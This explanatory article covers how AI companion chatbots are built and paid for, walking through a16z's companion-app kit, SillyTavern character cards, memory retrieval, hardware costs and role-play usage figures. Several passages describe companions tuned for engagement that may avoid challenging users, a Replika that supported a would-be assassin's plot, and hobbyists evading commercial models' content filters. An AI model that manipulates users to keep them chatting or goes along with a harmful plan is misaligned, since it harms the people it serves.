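# Open-source tools for building AI companion characters and their use in paid relationship apps

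## Companion chatbots: what they are made of and how they earn money

An AI companion is a chatbot that its maker presents as a lasting character with whom the user can have a friendship, romance or other personal relationship. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an expert review backed by many governments, uses much the same definition in its first update and adds that some companion services report tens of millions of active users. *Mapping the Parasocial AI Market* (2025) describes the relationship as lacking emotional reciprocity and calls it "parasocial", a word researchers first used for viewers' attachment to television performers.

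Conversational programs go back to ELIZA, built at MIT in the 1960s. The early ones followed scripts that matched a user's phrase to a prepared answer, so they were convincing only on a few topics. In a 2023 essay, the venture capital firm a16z, which invests in AI companies and so had reason to be optimistic, argued that large language models had removed this limit and that companions would soon be commonplace.

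Companion apps differ in how many characters they offer. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examined five popular ones. Replika gives each user a single companion, an animated figure in a room that the user can furnish. Nomi and Paradot start the user off with one character and allow more. HiWaifu and Linky offer large catalogues of characters to try. General assistants such as ChatGPT can also serve as companions. *Mapping the Parasocial AI Market* records that in July 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, added companion characters to its Grok app for paying subscribers.

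### The layers of a companion

A companion chatbot is built on a language model, a program that takes text and produces a likely continuation, one word fragment at a time. The model keeps nothing from one reply to the next, so with every message the app must resend whatever text keeps the character consistent from day to day.

The user types a message into the front end, usually a phone app or a web page. The back end, the program that runs the model, then assembles one long text. This text begins with the system prompt, a set of hidden instructions that give the model a name, a history, a manner of speaking, and perhaps a rule never to leave the role. Some facts from earlier conversations follow, then the most recent exchanges and the new message. The model continues the text, and the back end sends the continuation to the screen. The process repeats when the user answers.

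Companion apps need separate software for memory because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once. After a few weeks, the conversation exceeds that limit, and the software has to select what to include. It commonly stores past exchanges in a database and retrieves those closest in meaning to the new message. For example, when a user mentions a walk, it can retrieve an exchange that includes their dog's name. Separate models turn the written replies into speech and generate pictures of the character from a description, and both add to the running cost.

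Users of an ordinary app cannot see any of these layers. Someone who runs the software at home can read the system prompt and keep a copy of the model, but a customer of a commercial service can do neither. The company can also rewrite the prompt or replace the model without changing the character's name or face.

### Open code, open weights and further training

Open-source software is software whose code anyone may read, change and reuse under its licence. An open-weight model is a language model whose trained parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, anyone can download and run, though its maker may withhold the training data and the training code. Programmers can find out what open-source code does by reading it, but they can only run, test or further train a model's parameters. Many developers nevertheless call any model with downloadable parameters "open-source".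 MiniMax, a Chinese AI developer, uses the label for its M1 language model in the listing document it filed before its shares began trading in Hong Kong. An app and the model it uses can also differ in openness, since a free front end can send its messages to a closed commercial model, and a closed commercial app can run on an open-weight one.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on chosen examples. A developer who wants a warmer or more playful character collects dialogues in that style and has the model predict them piece by piece. After each batch, the training procedure adjusts the parameters slightly to make the words in the examples more probable. This costs far less than training a model from scratch, because the model can already use language and only its style has to change. Fine-tuning makes that style the default, so a system prompt doesn't have to request it in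 every exchange. Larger firms can keep a separate model just for companion chat. According to MiniMax's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), a model named M2-her runs the company's two companion apps, Talkie (sold abroad) and Xingye (sold in China), and is meant for natural, personalised conversation over long exchanges.

Training on user feedback uses customers' reactions instead of the developer's examples. Users rate replies, ask for different ones, write back or stop writing, and each of these leaves a record. a16z described people spending hours giving such feedback to improve their own characters. A company can use these records to train a reward model, a second model that scores replies by how well they meet a chosen goal. It can then have the language model write several replies and show the user the highest-scoring one, or train the language model itself to produce high-scoring replies.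 The method works equally well for any measurable goal. Training on ratings will favour replies that please users, while training on conversation length will favour replies that users answer, whether or not answering is good for them. A company's choice of goal depends partly on how it gets paid.

### What each way of charging rewards

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) lists subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising as the apps' main sources of income. It ties revenue directly to engagement, which may give apps a motive to keep users on them longer. This direct link holds for advertising but needs some qualification for subscriptions.

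MiniMax's accounts help explain why, because accounting rules require a company to state what it must deliver before it can count a payment as earned. Members pay a nonrefundable fee in advance, and MiniMax records it as revenue evenly over the membership period, however much they use the app. The seller gains when a free user starts paying and when that subscriber renews, while usage adds to its expenses. If a subscriber pays *p* a month and receives *n* replies that cost *c* each to generate, the seller keeps *p* − *cn*. In a hypothetical case where the subscriber pays $10 and each reply costs a tenth of a cent, the seller keeps $7 if the subscriber receives 3,000 replies and loses $2 if the subscriber receives 12,000.

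Running these chatbots is expensive. At MiniMax, the cloud computing that generates output for customers made up more than 90% of the cost of sales in every year the company reported. The cost of sales was 124.7% of revenue in 2023 and 76.7% in the first nine months of 2025. These figures cover the whole company, including a video generator that probably costs more to run than chat. Because each message adds to the computing bill, a subscription business has some reason to limit messages or use a cheaper model. Rauh and colleagues, who judged the text and images in the five apps they studied to be far from the state of the art, suspect savings of this sort. But companies still have an incentive to build attachment, because people seldom renew a companion they have stopped caring about, and the most profitable subscriber is one who would hate to lose the character but doesn't write to it much.

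With in-app currency, the user instead buys credits in advance and spends them on gifts or clothes for the character, or on more and better generated content. MiniMax records revenue from a consumable item when the user consumes it, so the seller earns again only if the user buys again. All five apps that Rauh and colleagues studied have such a currency. It partly hides the real price, and leftover credits give the user a reason to return.

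Charging per image or call also gives companies a reason to encourage repeat spending, but each sale can cover its own computing cost. Charging by the minute gives them a reason to prolong conversations as well. The a16z essay gives the example of CarynAI, a voice chatbot that imitated the influencer Caryn Marjorie for $1 a minute and brought in $72,000 in its first week. If all of that revenue came from the per-minute charge, users talked to it for about 1,200 hours.

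Advertisers pay when somebody views or clicks an advert, so the seller does profit when people use the app longer and more often. HiWaifu plays a full-screen video every time the user opens a chat. The seller earns *n*(*a* − *c*) from *n* replies, where *a* is the average advertising income per reply and *c* is the cost of each reply. This grows with every message as long as *a* is larger than *c*. MiniMax expects advertising to keep contributing to its income as its users and their engagement increase.

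Most companies combine these methods. The income of Talkie and Xingye, in millions of US dollars, shows one such mixture:

| Source of income | 2023 | 2024 | January–September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | 0 | 14.6 | 11.2 |
| Subscriptions | 0.6 | 4.0 | 6.6 |
| In-app credits | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Total | 0.8 | 19.5 | 18.8 |

Advertising brought in three quarters of the income in 2024 and about 60% in the first nine months of 2025, as subscriptions grew. The two apps averaged 20 million monthly users in those nine months. About 1.39 million people paid, spending about $5 each over the whole period. The company could earn money from the large majority who paid nothing only by selling their attention to advertisers. MiniMax also counted 51 million newly activated devices in the same months, far more than the average number of monthly users, so many people must have tried an app and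 left. Users who leave bring in no more money under any of these methods, so companies in the field track retention, the share of a group of new users who are still using the product after a given number of days.

### The size of the market

Published counts of companion apps appear to mix yearly launches with totals. Rauh and colleagues give 16 active apps in 2022, 86 in 2024 and 337 in July 2025. *In 5 Years, Everyone Will Have an AI Companion, Says Mustafa Suleyman*, an article in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East that credits the analytics firm Appfigures, has the number going from 16 in 2022 to 128 in 2025, "for a total of 337". Since 128 and 337 cannot both be totals for 2025, most likely 16, 86 and 128 are the apps launched in each of those years, and 337 is everything on the market by July 2025. The three yearly figures add up to 230, which leaves 107 apps for 2023 and the years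 before 2022. If so, the market grew quickly but did not multiply twentyfold from a base of 16, because earlier apps such as Replika, on sale since 2017, already existed.

Revenue is the better guide for 2026. In *State of AI Apps 2026*, a report by the market research firm Sensor Tower, Ma (2026) estimates that companion apps earned $150 million in the first quarter, more than twelve times as much as in the same quarter of 2023. The estimate covers mobile purchases, so advertising and website payments probably add to it. ChatGPT earned far more, nearly $1.3 billion on mobile in a single quarter, and generative AI apps as a whole grew faster, more than 32-fold over the same three years. Ma also finds that companion app revenue is growing much faster than the number of users, which means that sellers are earning more per user. No company yet dominates the market.

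### Who uses companions, and why

Estimates of how many people use AI for companionship vary widely depending on what surveys count. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that in a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026) reports that 27% of American adults who use the internet have significant emotional or social interactions with AI, and that a third of that group consider the chatbot a friend. Rauh and colleagues cite a global survey from June 2025 in which 70.5% had used AI for emotional support, and a survey of 1,060 American teenagers in which 72% had tried a companion at least once and 52% were regular users. The Elon survey covered general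 assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini, so it shows how widespread the behaviour is but is a poor guide to how many people pay for a companion app.

The people in the Elon survey use the chatbot to confide, ask about important decisions and rehearse romantic or other situations. Half of them feel better after talking to it when stressed or upset, according to a Korean news article on the survey, *"사람보다 네가 더 좋아"…AI에게 속마음 털어놓는 시대* (Kim, 2026). The article also describes a poll of 1,110 young Korean job seekers. Asked where they turn first with a worry, 31% named a friend, 26% generative AI, 18% family and 13% a partner. Entertainment and erotic role-play are also reasons for using companion chatbots, and a16z saw a "high willingness to pay" in romance.

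Loneliness is linked to the use of AI companions, but it is hard to say how. About 93% of Gallup's respondents had at least one strong friendship in person, so companions are not used only by people without friends. People who used AI as a companion did report more loneliness, but as Gault notes, the researchers could not tell whether lonely people turn to AI, whether AI affects their social lives, or whether something else explains both the loneliness and the AI use. Most users are lukewarm about the relationship. In most countries they rated its quality as medium, and the share who rated it high ranged from 12% in Poland to almost half in Australia. The American public is warier. The Pew Research Center survey report *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (Yam, 2026) found that more people think chatbots hurt those who use them for social and mental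 health support than think they help.

Strong attachment is probably the experience of a minority, but these users matter to the seller because they are the most likely to stay and pay. This isn't sinister in itself. A café also depends on its regulars, and the need to keep them is a good reason to serve decent coffee. But a companion company has more control than a café owner, because it profits from users' attachment to a character and also shapes that character. It writes the character's instructions, chooses the model, decides which reactions to favour in training and sets the price of continuing. It can most easily measure whether people stay, which doesn't show whether staying does them good.

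## The a16z companion-app: a free starter kit from an investor

In mid-2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) published companion-app, a small working companion chatbot, on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Anyone could copy the program, write a character for it and put it online. Its README (documentation page), *AI Companion App (based on AI Getting Started template)*, presents the program purely as a tutorial for people curious about how chatbots are built. It lists the possible uses as romance ("AI girlfriends / boyfriends"), friendship, entertainment and coaching, in that order.

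The firm had already led a $150 million funding round in Character.AI, a platform where users create characters and chat with them. The March 2023 deal valued the company at $1 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Character.AI personalized chatbot service raises $150M at $1B valuation* (2023). The README recommends Character.AI to readers who want to see what a leading chat platform looks like, and the kit has an optional command for moving a companion to that platform, which a16z partly owned. The command writes the chat history to one file and the data needed to re-create the character to another.

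### The path of one message

A developer starts by writing a text file about the character. The file opens with a preamble, a few sentences of instruction that go into every prompt. Next come some lines of sample dialogue, which help the model pick up the character's voice. The rest is backstory, which can be any length because the app adds a piece of it to the prompt only when it seems relevant to the conversation. In the README's example, the preamble introduces Sebastian, a travel blogger who loves diet coke and dislikes questions about his past. Only the backstory reveals that he is a spy. If a user talks to him only about soft drinks, the model may never receive the passage on his espionage training.

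The app finds the relevant pieces by comparing meanings. Before the first conversation, the developer runs a command that converts the backstory into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meanings of passages. The model that produces them has learned to give similar lists to passages with similar meanings. In this kit, each list, or vector, has 1,536 numbers. The app stores the vectors in a vector database, which can quickly find the ones closest to a new vector.

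When the user writes something, the app converts the current exchange into a vector too and looks up the nearest passages. The README calls this "similarity search" without naming the measure. Pinecone, the kit's standard vector database, uses cosine similarity unless the developer picks another measure, and the database company Neon considers cosine similarity the best choice for vectors that represent text. For two vectors **a** and **b** with *n* numbers each, the formula is

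cos(**a**, **b**) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (|**a**| × |**b**|), where |**a**| = √(a₁² + a₂² + … + aₙ²).

The top line multiplies the vectors number by number and adds up the results. Dividing by the two lengths keeps a passage from scoring higher just because its numbers are large. A score of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and a score near 0 means the passages have little to do with each other.

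The app stores the conversation's messages separately, as a queue in a database run by the company Upstash, and copies the recent ones into the prompt.

Suppose a developer invents Ines, a retired ferry captain. The preamble describes her as dry but kind and tells the model to answer in one or two sentences. On Monday a user named Tom mentions that his driving test is on Thursday. On Wednesday evening he writes that he keeps imagining himself stalling in front of the examiner. Three numbers per vector are enough to show the calculation, so let his message become (2, 1, 0). The app compares it with three passages from Ines's backstory:

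| Passage | Vector | Calculation | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| She hit a pier during her captain's exam | (3, 1, 1) | 7 / (√5 × √11) | 0.94 |
| She worked the night crossing for twenty years | (1, 0, 2) | 2 / (√5 × √5) | 0.40 |
| She can cook nothing but lentil soup | (0, 1, 3) | 1 / (√5 × √10) | 0.14 |

If the app takes only the best match, it retrieves the passage about the pier. It then builds a prompt from the preamble, the sample dialogue, that passage, the messages since Monday and Tom's latest one. The model writes Ines's next line, perhaps "I hit a pier in front of my examiner and they still gave me a ferry. Thursday will be fine." The app got the detail about the pier from the vector database and the mention of Thursday from the queue.

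In a browser, Tom sees the words as the model produces them. He can also text Ines once he has verified his phone number. Twilio, a company that connects software to the phone network, supplies a number for Ines and forwards his texts to the app. The app uses the same history for both, so he can start on the website and continue by text.

This design preserves Ines's past better than Tom's. Her backstory stays in the vector database, where the app can always find it, but his remarks are only in the queue. Once the queue is too long for the prompt, the model will stop receiving his remark about Thursday, although Upstash still stores it. A developer can fix this by converting the conversation into embeddings as well, so the app can search old messages by meaning. Later tutorials focus on this problem. In *Building an AI companion with persistent memory*, sm1ck provides a runnable Telegram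 bot to address it and argues that even established apps still struggle to recall older conversations reliably.

Searching by meaning has its own weakness, since the closest passage isn't always the one that matters. If Tom once said he had stopped drinking, a message about Friday's party may not be close enough in meaning to retrieve the remark, and Ines may suggest a toast. Emotion Machine's *Three Memory Architectures for AI Companions* describes moving from a vector database to a running scratchpad of notes and then to a system of files, each time because of the previous version's limitations. The essay calls memory the hardest product problem in the field.

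### What a paid service would still need

Much of the kit consists of connections to other companies' services. The developer opens an account with each company and pastes its access keys into a settings file. The README covers some of what a paid companion service needs and omits the rest:

| Part of a paid service | In the README |
|---|---|
| Login | Clerk, an outside login service |
| Language model | OpenAI's models, or Vicuna on the servers of the company Replicate |
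| Memory | Pinecone or Supabase for the backstory, Upstash for the conversation |
| Hosting | Fly.io, whose free plan covers one running copy |
| Payment | No mention |
| Age checks | No mention |
| Moderation | No mention |
| Crisis handling | No mention |
| Data protection | No guidance, and the developer must delete old chats by hand |

A tutorial doesn't have to cover all of this, and a16z is frank about the kit's faults. The README's section on shortcomings begins "Oh, there are so many," but the faults it lists are technical. For instance, the screen shows only the latest exchange, and the app usually fails without an error message when something goes wrong on the server. A silent failure would annoy a developer testing the kit, but it would be more serious for a user who had just written something desperate and got no answer.

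The README comes closest to discussing moderation in its advice on choosing a model. It says OpenAI's models reply faster, while Vicuna, an open-weight model, is "less censored and more dynamic" and a common choice for romantic chatbots. A developer who chooses Vicuna for a romantic companion gives up some of the limits that OpenAI builds into its models, and the README suggests no replacements.

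Payment is probably the easiest part to add. Code With Antonio's 2023 video course, *Build an AI Companion SaaS*, teaches viewers to build a companion website from much the same components, including Clerk, Pinecone and Upstash, and to connect it to the payment company Stripe. The course lasts about six and a half hours, with a little over an hour on payment and no chapters on age checks, moderation or crises. In *AI SaaS Companion with Next.js 13, React, Tailwind, Prisma, Stripe, PlanetScale, Upstash*, nayak-nirmalya credits the course's teacher and offers the code for a similar site, with a monthly subscription and a free tier that caps use.

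Handling crises takes more thought because the model answers in character. If a user writes to Ines about suicide, the model receives the message along with an instruction to be dry and brief. A developer could add a filter that checks each message for signs of a crisis before the model receives it and, if it finds any, have the app show a helpline instead of the character's reply. A simple list of words will miss people who express themselves indirectly, so the filter needs its own testing.

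Data protection is difficult partly because so many companies are involved. In the worked example, the language model's provider receives Tom's messages, Upstash stores them, Clerk has his login details, and Twilio handles his texts and phone number. Commercial apps have trouble protecting data too. *Ex Machina* (2026), a forensic study of six companion apps with more than 25 million combined downloads, found that the apps often kept sensitive information on the user's device and protected it inconsistently. The researchers wrote tools to extract data such as readable conversation logs and login tokens. In some cases, identifiers shared between apps could be used to link one person's activity across them.

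### Newer kits with voices and faces

Companion-app is no longer under active development. SourcePulse's software directory entry, *companion-app*, lists 5,865 stars (bookmarks from GitHub users) and dates the last change to a year earlier. Other programmers have since made the kit easier to install. For example, cocktailpeanut's *companion-app.pinokio* provides a script that prompts the user for the access keys, downloads the code and prepares the embeddings.

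Newer projects go well beyond text. Moeru AI's *airi* (2024) is a free companion that users run themselves, on the web or on a Mac or Windows computer. It talks in real time and can play Minecraft. Moeru AI wants it to match Neuro-sama, an AI character that livestreams games, and also advertises it as a self-hosted, user-owned version of the companions in xAI's Grok app. The project began in December 2024 and had 37,091 stars by April 2026, more than six times as many as SourcePulse counted for companion-app. Stars measure programmers' interest and don't show how many people talk to the character.

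Adding speech has also become cheap. *Build an AI companion app with voice and persistent memory*, a tutorial from Mem0, which sells memory software, uses a free program to turn speech into text. The program runs on an ordinary processor and takes about a second for a short recording. For spoken replies, the tutorial uses a text-to-speech tool that has Microsoft's voices and needs no access key. A small commercial OpenAI model writes the replies, so each one still costs money.

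The developer Darshan assembled a test version of a companion for the iPhone and iPad from existing parts in three nights. *Meet your AI Waifu* ("waifu" is fans' slang for an anime character they adore) describes an animated 3D woman who holds hands-free conversations, sees through the phone's camera and remembers details from earlier talks. The avatar came from another open-source project and the voice from the company ElevenLabs. The user chooses a commercial model such as Gemini or Claude and supplies the access key. Darshan gives no evidence of how well the memory works over months. In a later comment, Darshan reports having connected the character to a Mac in a single morning, so that a spoken request can start Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which then builds a website.

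Projects like these are mostly for people who are comfortable with code, though ready-made programs such as SillyTavern let others run a companion at home. Companies can now get the features that set a product apart in 2023, such as memory and a voice, free or cheaply. The parts missing from a16z's README still require staff and continuing attention.

### The investor's case and a critic's reply

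The firm set out its reasons for backing companions in several essays before it released the kit. In *Embracing the Future*, Chan (2023) bases the argument on a hierarchy of emotional needs, modelled on Abraham Maslow's, in which people want to be seen, to belong, to be admired and, most of all, to be understood. Chan argues that social media meets the first three needs through posts, contacts and likes, but that no app has made people feel understood. A chatbot might, because it asks probing questions and recalls the answers. It is available when an insomniac wants to talk, and a person with social anxiety can practise on it. It also won't gossip or suddenly stop replying, so users may be more honest with it than with a friend.

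a16z added a social argument in its June essay on companions. In 2019, 38% of American adults had no spouse or live-in partner, up from 29% in the 1990s, and many existing relationships already take place largely through screens. The essay also points to a shortage of affordable therapists, while conceding that most companions of the time were not equipped to deal with mental health conditions. Its commercial argument concerns hobbyists. The most sophisticated users were assembling their own companions and evading the filters of commercial models, and some underground hosting services had tens of thousands of users. The essay describes these people as fringe developers who are "building tomorrow's mainstream products". An investor who believes this has good reason to give them a free kit, since some of them may later start companies.

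Harrison Dupré sharply criticized the kit in *Venture Capital Firm Releases Instructions for Creating AI Girlfriend*, an article on the technology news site Futurism. Harrison Dupré finds it notable that romance was "use case number one" and that a16z had invested in Character.AI, and argues that companions seem understanding because they imitate human contact that people badly need, and that it is unclear whether they benefit users. The article cites an allegation that a chatbot played a part in a Belgian man's suicide, and the case of a would-be assassin whose Replika companion had supported his plot. It also mentions experts' warnings that controlling a "perfect" partner may prepare users poorly for relationships with people.

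The order of the list is weak evidence of what the firm wants, but it matches the June essay, which describes many of the popular uses as romantic and willingness to pay for them as high. Neither of the two criminal and medical cases involved the kit, and individual cases can't show how often companions do harm or whether the same people would have been harmed without one. They do show the kind of conversation a companion may have to handle, and the README contains no advice on it.

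The forensic study also seems to weaken Chan's comparison with gossiping friends. The software around a chatbot can send a secret to other companies or leave it readable on a phone, even though the chatbot itself has no motive to gossip. Users who are more candid with a companion than with a friend have more to lose if that happens.

Chan anticipates an objection that Harrison Dupré doesn't raise. A good friend gives honest feedback, but companions are unlikely to challenge their users repeatedly, especially when doing so would hurt their feelings. Chan expects developers to solve this "tough love" problem by having the chatbot learn a user's values and ask hard questions when necessary. This is technically plausible, since even a preamble can tell a character to disagree. Whether a company would want such a character depends on what it measures. In *Investing in Character.AI*, which announced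 a16z's investment, Wang (2023) praises conversation that "captures and holds the consumer's attention". Wang, who was joining the company's board, reports that users spent an average of two hours a day on the platform, and that the company used their interactions to improve its model. Some users credited characters with emotional support, and one with the decision to stay in high school. But if hard questions make people close the app, training a model to hold their attention will also train it not to ask those questions.

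## SillyTavern: companions that users run for themselves

SillyTavern is a free front end for chatting with characters. Users install it on their own computers and connect it to a language model of their choice. According to SillyTavern's documentation, it began in February 2023 as a fork (a copy of the code that other programmers develop separately) of TavernAI 1.2.8, an earlier program of the same kind. More than 300 people have contributed since. They call it a passion project and accept no donations to it, though users may give money to individual contributors.

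The project is large for its kind and still growing. The software directory Ecosyste.ms listed 13,267 GitHub stars for it in April 2025, and another directory, DEV.co, listed about 30,400 in July 2026. The later figure is roughly five times as many as a16z's kit had. The number of users is unknown because people run the program on their own computers and there is no customer list.

SillyTavern is released under the GNU Affero General Public License (AGPL-3.0). Anyone may use, change and sell the program, but whoever passes on copies must provide the source code under the same licence. The Affero version also requires a company that changes the program and lets people use it over a network to offer those people the changed code. A company could therefore charge for a companion website built on SillyTavern, but it couldn't keep its changes to the program secret. It normally wouldn't have to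 share its language model or characters, because they aren't part of the program. Security would be an obstacle, though, because the developers warn in the documentation that the server is "not secure enough for exposure to the public internet". Several people can still share one installation through a mode with separate, password-protected accounts.

### What a character card contains

A character card is a shareable file that holds everything the program needs to present a character. The original format has six fields, and SillyTavern's *Character Design* explains how the program uses each of them. Ines, the retired ferry captain invented earlier to illustrate a16z's kit, could have this card:

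| Field | Purpose | Time in the prompt | Entry for Ines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Labels each of the character's lines | Always | Ines |
| Description | Gives the main facts | Always | Captained a night ferry for twenty years and once hit a pier |
| Personality | Sums up her traits | Always | Dry, kind, brief |
| Scenario | Sets the situation | Always | Tom has sat down at her table in the harbour café |
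| First message | Opens the chat and sets its style | Until newer messages push it out | "Sit. You look like a man with an exam." |
| Example dialogue | Shows how she talks | Until the chat needs the space | Two short exchanges about the weather |

The developers advise making the first message long because a character that opens with one line is likely to keep giving one-line answers, although those would suit Ines.

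According to Chatbot Manager's *V2 AI Character Cards, Additions to V1* (2025), the second version of the format added support for several greetings, notes that only the human reader sees, a "character book" of background facts, and two kinds of instruction to the model. SillyTavern's *Characters* lists the instructions as a main prompt, which replaces the program's usual system prompt, and post-history instructions, which follow the conversation.

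These two fields give a card's author a good deal of control over strangers' conversations. Models tend to give more weight to text near the end of the prompt, so a line there telling Ines never to leave her role could outweigh a gentler instruction at the top. Users can open the card and delete that line, but those who import a card without reading it are not much better off than customers of a commercial app.

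### How a character travels inside a picture

Cards usually circulate as portraits of the character in PNG, a common image format. A PNG file consists of labelled blocks called chunks, some of which hold the pixels, while others can hold text that image viewers don't display. According to MegaNova's *How to Export Your Character as a CCv3 Card (SillyTavern Compatible)*, a guide from a commercial character service, the software writes the character's fields as JSON, a plain-text format for named values. It then converts the JSON to base64, a code that represents any data with 64 ordinary characters, and stores the result in a text chunk. The name "Ines", for example, becomes "SW5lcw==".

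The *character card parser*, a copy of the program code for this step, shows that the software saves the character twice, under the label "chara" for the second version of the format and "ccv3" for the third. When it opens a card that has both, it uses the newer one. Anyone with the picture can decode the whole character, because Base64 is not encryption. SillyTavern's *FAQ* warns that some programs and file managers strip the hidden text when they save the image, leaving only a portrait.

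Because the format is shared, a character can move between free programs and commercial sites. MegaNova names Chub.ai, RisuAI and SpicyChat among the services that accept its exported cards, and SillyTavern can import a character from a web address. This makes it easier for customers to leave a seller, but the card contains only the character, not the conversations or the language model. A user who leaves also needs to export the chat history, and Ines may sound quite different on another model.

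### Fitting the character into a limited context

A model's context is the text it can process at one time, and developers measure it in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. By default, SillyTavern's *Context Template* puts the system prompt and the card at the beginning, then the example dialogue, then the chat history. The permanent parts of the card take up space in every request. If *C* is the context limit, *R* the space reserved for the reply, *P* the permanent text and *W* the background notes in use, the space left for the conversation is

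*H* = *C* − *R* − *P* − *W*.

Early models left little room for the conversation. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, 1,000 of them taken up by permanent text and 300 reserved for the reply, a model has 748 left for the conversation, before any background notes are added. The developers estimate that such a model can "remember" about three exchanges. When the conversation no longer fits, the program drops the example dialogue first and then the oldest messages.

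Background notes, which SillyTavern calls World Info, save space because they enter the prompt only when relevant. Each note has keywords and a text, which the program inserts when it finds one of the keywords in recent messages. According to SillyTavern's *World Info*, the keywords themselves stay out of the prompt, so the text has to make sense alone. If several notes are active, those with higher order numbers go nearer the end, where they have more influence. This method takes less computation and is more predictable than a16z's search by meaning, but it is more literal, so a note with the keyword "driving test" will stay inactive if Tom mentions only his examiner.

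By default, such notes can fill up to 25% of the context, according to the community guide *World Info Encyclopedia*. On the early model, notes of that length would leave only 236 tokens for the conversation, less than one ordinary exchange of about 300 tokens. With the same card and a context of 8,192 tokens, they would leave 4,844, enough for about sixteen exchanges. Newer models have room for much longer cards, but authors still limit their length. The character site JanitorAI recommends in *The Basics* that characters use fewer than 2,500 permanent tokens, because larger ones can make the model lose track of the chat sooner.

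### A paid model or one at home

SillyTavern contains no language model, so every user has to connect it to one. The simplest choice is a commercial model on a company's servers. According to the developers' FAQ, these models write best, but they cost money and refuse certain subjects, and the company logs everything on its server. A model on the user's own computer costs nothing per message, works offline and keeps the chats on that machine. But it needs a powerful computer and more setup and, according to the FAQ, writes worse dialogue.

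The cost of using a remote model depends mostly on the text that the program resends with every message. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) lists the prices of that model, made by the Chinese company Moonshot, as $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. At those prices, an 8,000-token prompt would cost 1.6 cents and a 250-token reply a quarter of a cent, so a thousand replies would come to $18.50. Discounts for recently processed text would lower the bill, and any reasoning the model writes before its answer would raise it. A supplier that charges by the token earns more from every extra message, unlike a company that charges a flat subscription.

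Users can also run models for free through AI Horde, a network of volunteers' computers, but they give up the privacy of a local model because their prompts go to those computers.

Whether a model can run at home depends chiefly on the memory of the graphics card, the part of a computer that does most of the model's calculations. As Modular's *Calculating GPU memory for serving LLMs* explains, the parameters must stay in that memory while the model works, and the space they need depends on their number and precision. In bytes,

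memory = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8.

Models often store each parameter in 16 bits. Quantisation uses fewer bits, which saves memory but somewhat reduces quality. At 4 bits each, 12 billion parameters take up 12 billion × 4 ÷ 8 = 6 billion bytes, or 6 gigabytes.

| Model size | At 16 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 6 billion parameters | 12 GB | 3 GB |
| 12 billion | 24 GB | 6 GB |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 35 GB |
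| 3 trillion | 6,000 GB | 1,500 GB |

SillyTavern's developers recommend a graphics card with at least 6 gigabytes of memory for local models. The 12-billion-parameter model would fill that card, leaving no memory for the context, so 8 gigabytes is a more realistic minimum for this model. With a smaller card, the user can shorten the context or move part of the model to the computer's main processor. Vulkan's *Hardware & VRAM Budgeting* estimates that moving 10 of a model's 60 layers frees a few gigabytes and reduces its speed by about 20%.

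### Role-play models then and now

When SillyTavern began, hobbyists had few models to choose from. One of the best known was Pygmalion 6B, a 6-billion-parameter model that volunteers had made by fine-tuning the open-weight model GPT-J on dialogue. It could hold a conversation in character, but it had the same 2,048-token limit as the tight example above, so the start of the conversation soon no longer fit and stopped influencing its replies. Llama 2, which Meta released in July 2023, doubled the limit, and hobbyists fine-tuned many versions of it.

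The best open-weight models are now close to the best closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched an open-weight model's score on a general index of ability. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The top closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

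Few people can take advantage of this at home. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). Even at 4 bits per parameter, it needs 1,500 gigabytes of memory, 250 times as much as the 12-billion-parameter model. Someone who wants that quality will normally rent it from a company, and a model that fits on a home graphics card is probably much more than three months behind. General ability is also an imperfect guide to how well a model plays a character. SillyTavern's guide to local models, *Self-hosted AI models*, does not name a best one because there is no standard scale for ranking them.

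### How much open-weight use is role-play

The largest published count comes from OpenRouter, which passes requests to hundreds of models and is one of the back ends SillyTavern supports. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by OpenRouter and a16z, analysed records of more than 100 trillion tokens. Role-play made up about 52% of the tokens that open-weight models handled, while programming, the next largest use, made up 15–20%. Open-weight models handled roughly a third of all OpenRouter traffic by late 2025, so role-play on them was about a sixth of the total.

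Open-weight models were also gaining ground within role-play, where closed models' share of tokens fell from about 70% in May 2025 to 42% by the autumn. Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that open-weight models attract these users because they have fewer content filters and are easier to customise. This is plausible, but the researchers saw only records about the requests and couldn't check users' reasons.

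Role-play is a wider category than companionship. An automatic classifier labelled nearly 60% of role-play tokens on all models as role-playing games, 15.6% as writers' resources and 15.4% as adult content. It used a sample of about 0.25% of requests and read at most the first 1,000 characters of each prompt. SillyTavern normally puts the character card near the beginning of the prompt, so the classifier may often have labelled the character's description without reaching the user's message. Regular conversations that a lonely person has with a fantasy character for company could easily be labelled as a game.

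The figures also measure the amount of text, not the number of users. A long card adds to the total repeatedly because it is sent again with every message. The figures leave out everyone who runs a model at home, and Aubakirova and colleagues note that the models people most often host themselves are small. The 52% is good evidence that role-play is a main use of open-weight models on a large commercial service, but it can't show how many people keep a companion on their own computer.

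### The case for running a companion at home

Someone who runs SillyTavern, the model and the character card on one computer doesn't deal with a seller after buying the hardware. Nobody earns more when the user chats longer or trains the model on how long they stay. The chats remain on the user's disk and never pass through a company's servers, though someone with access to the computer could still read them.

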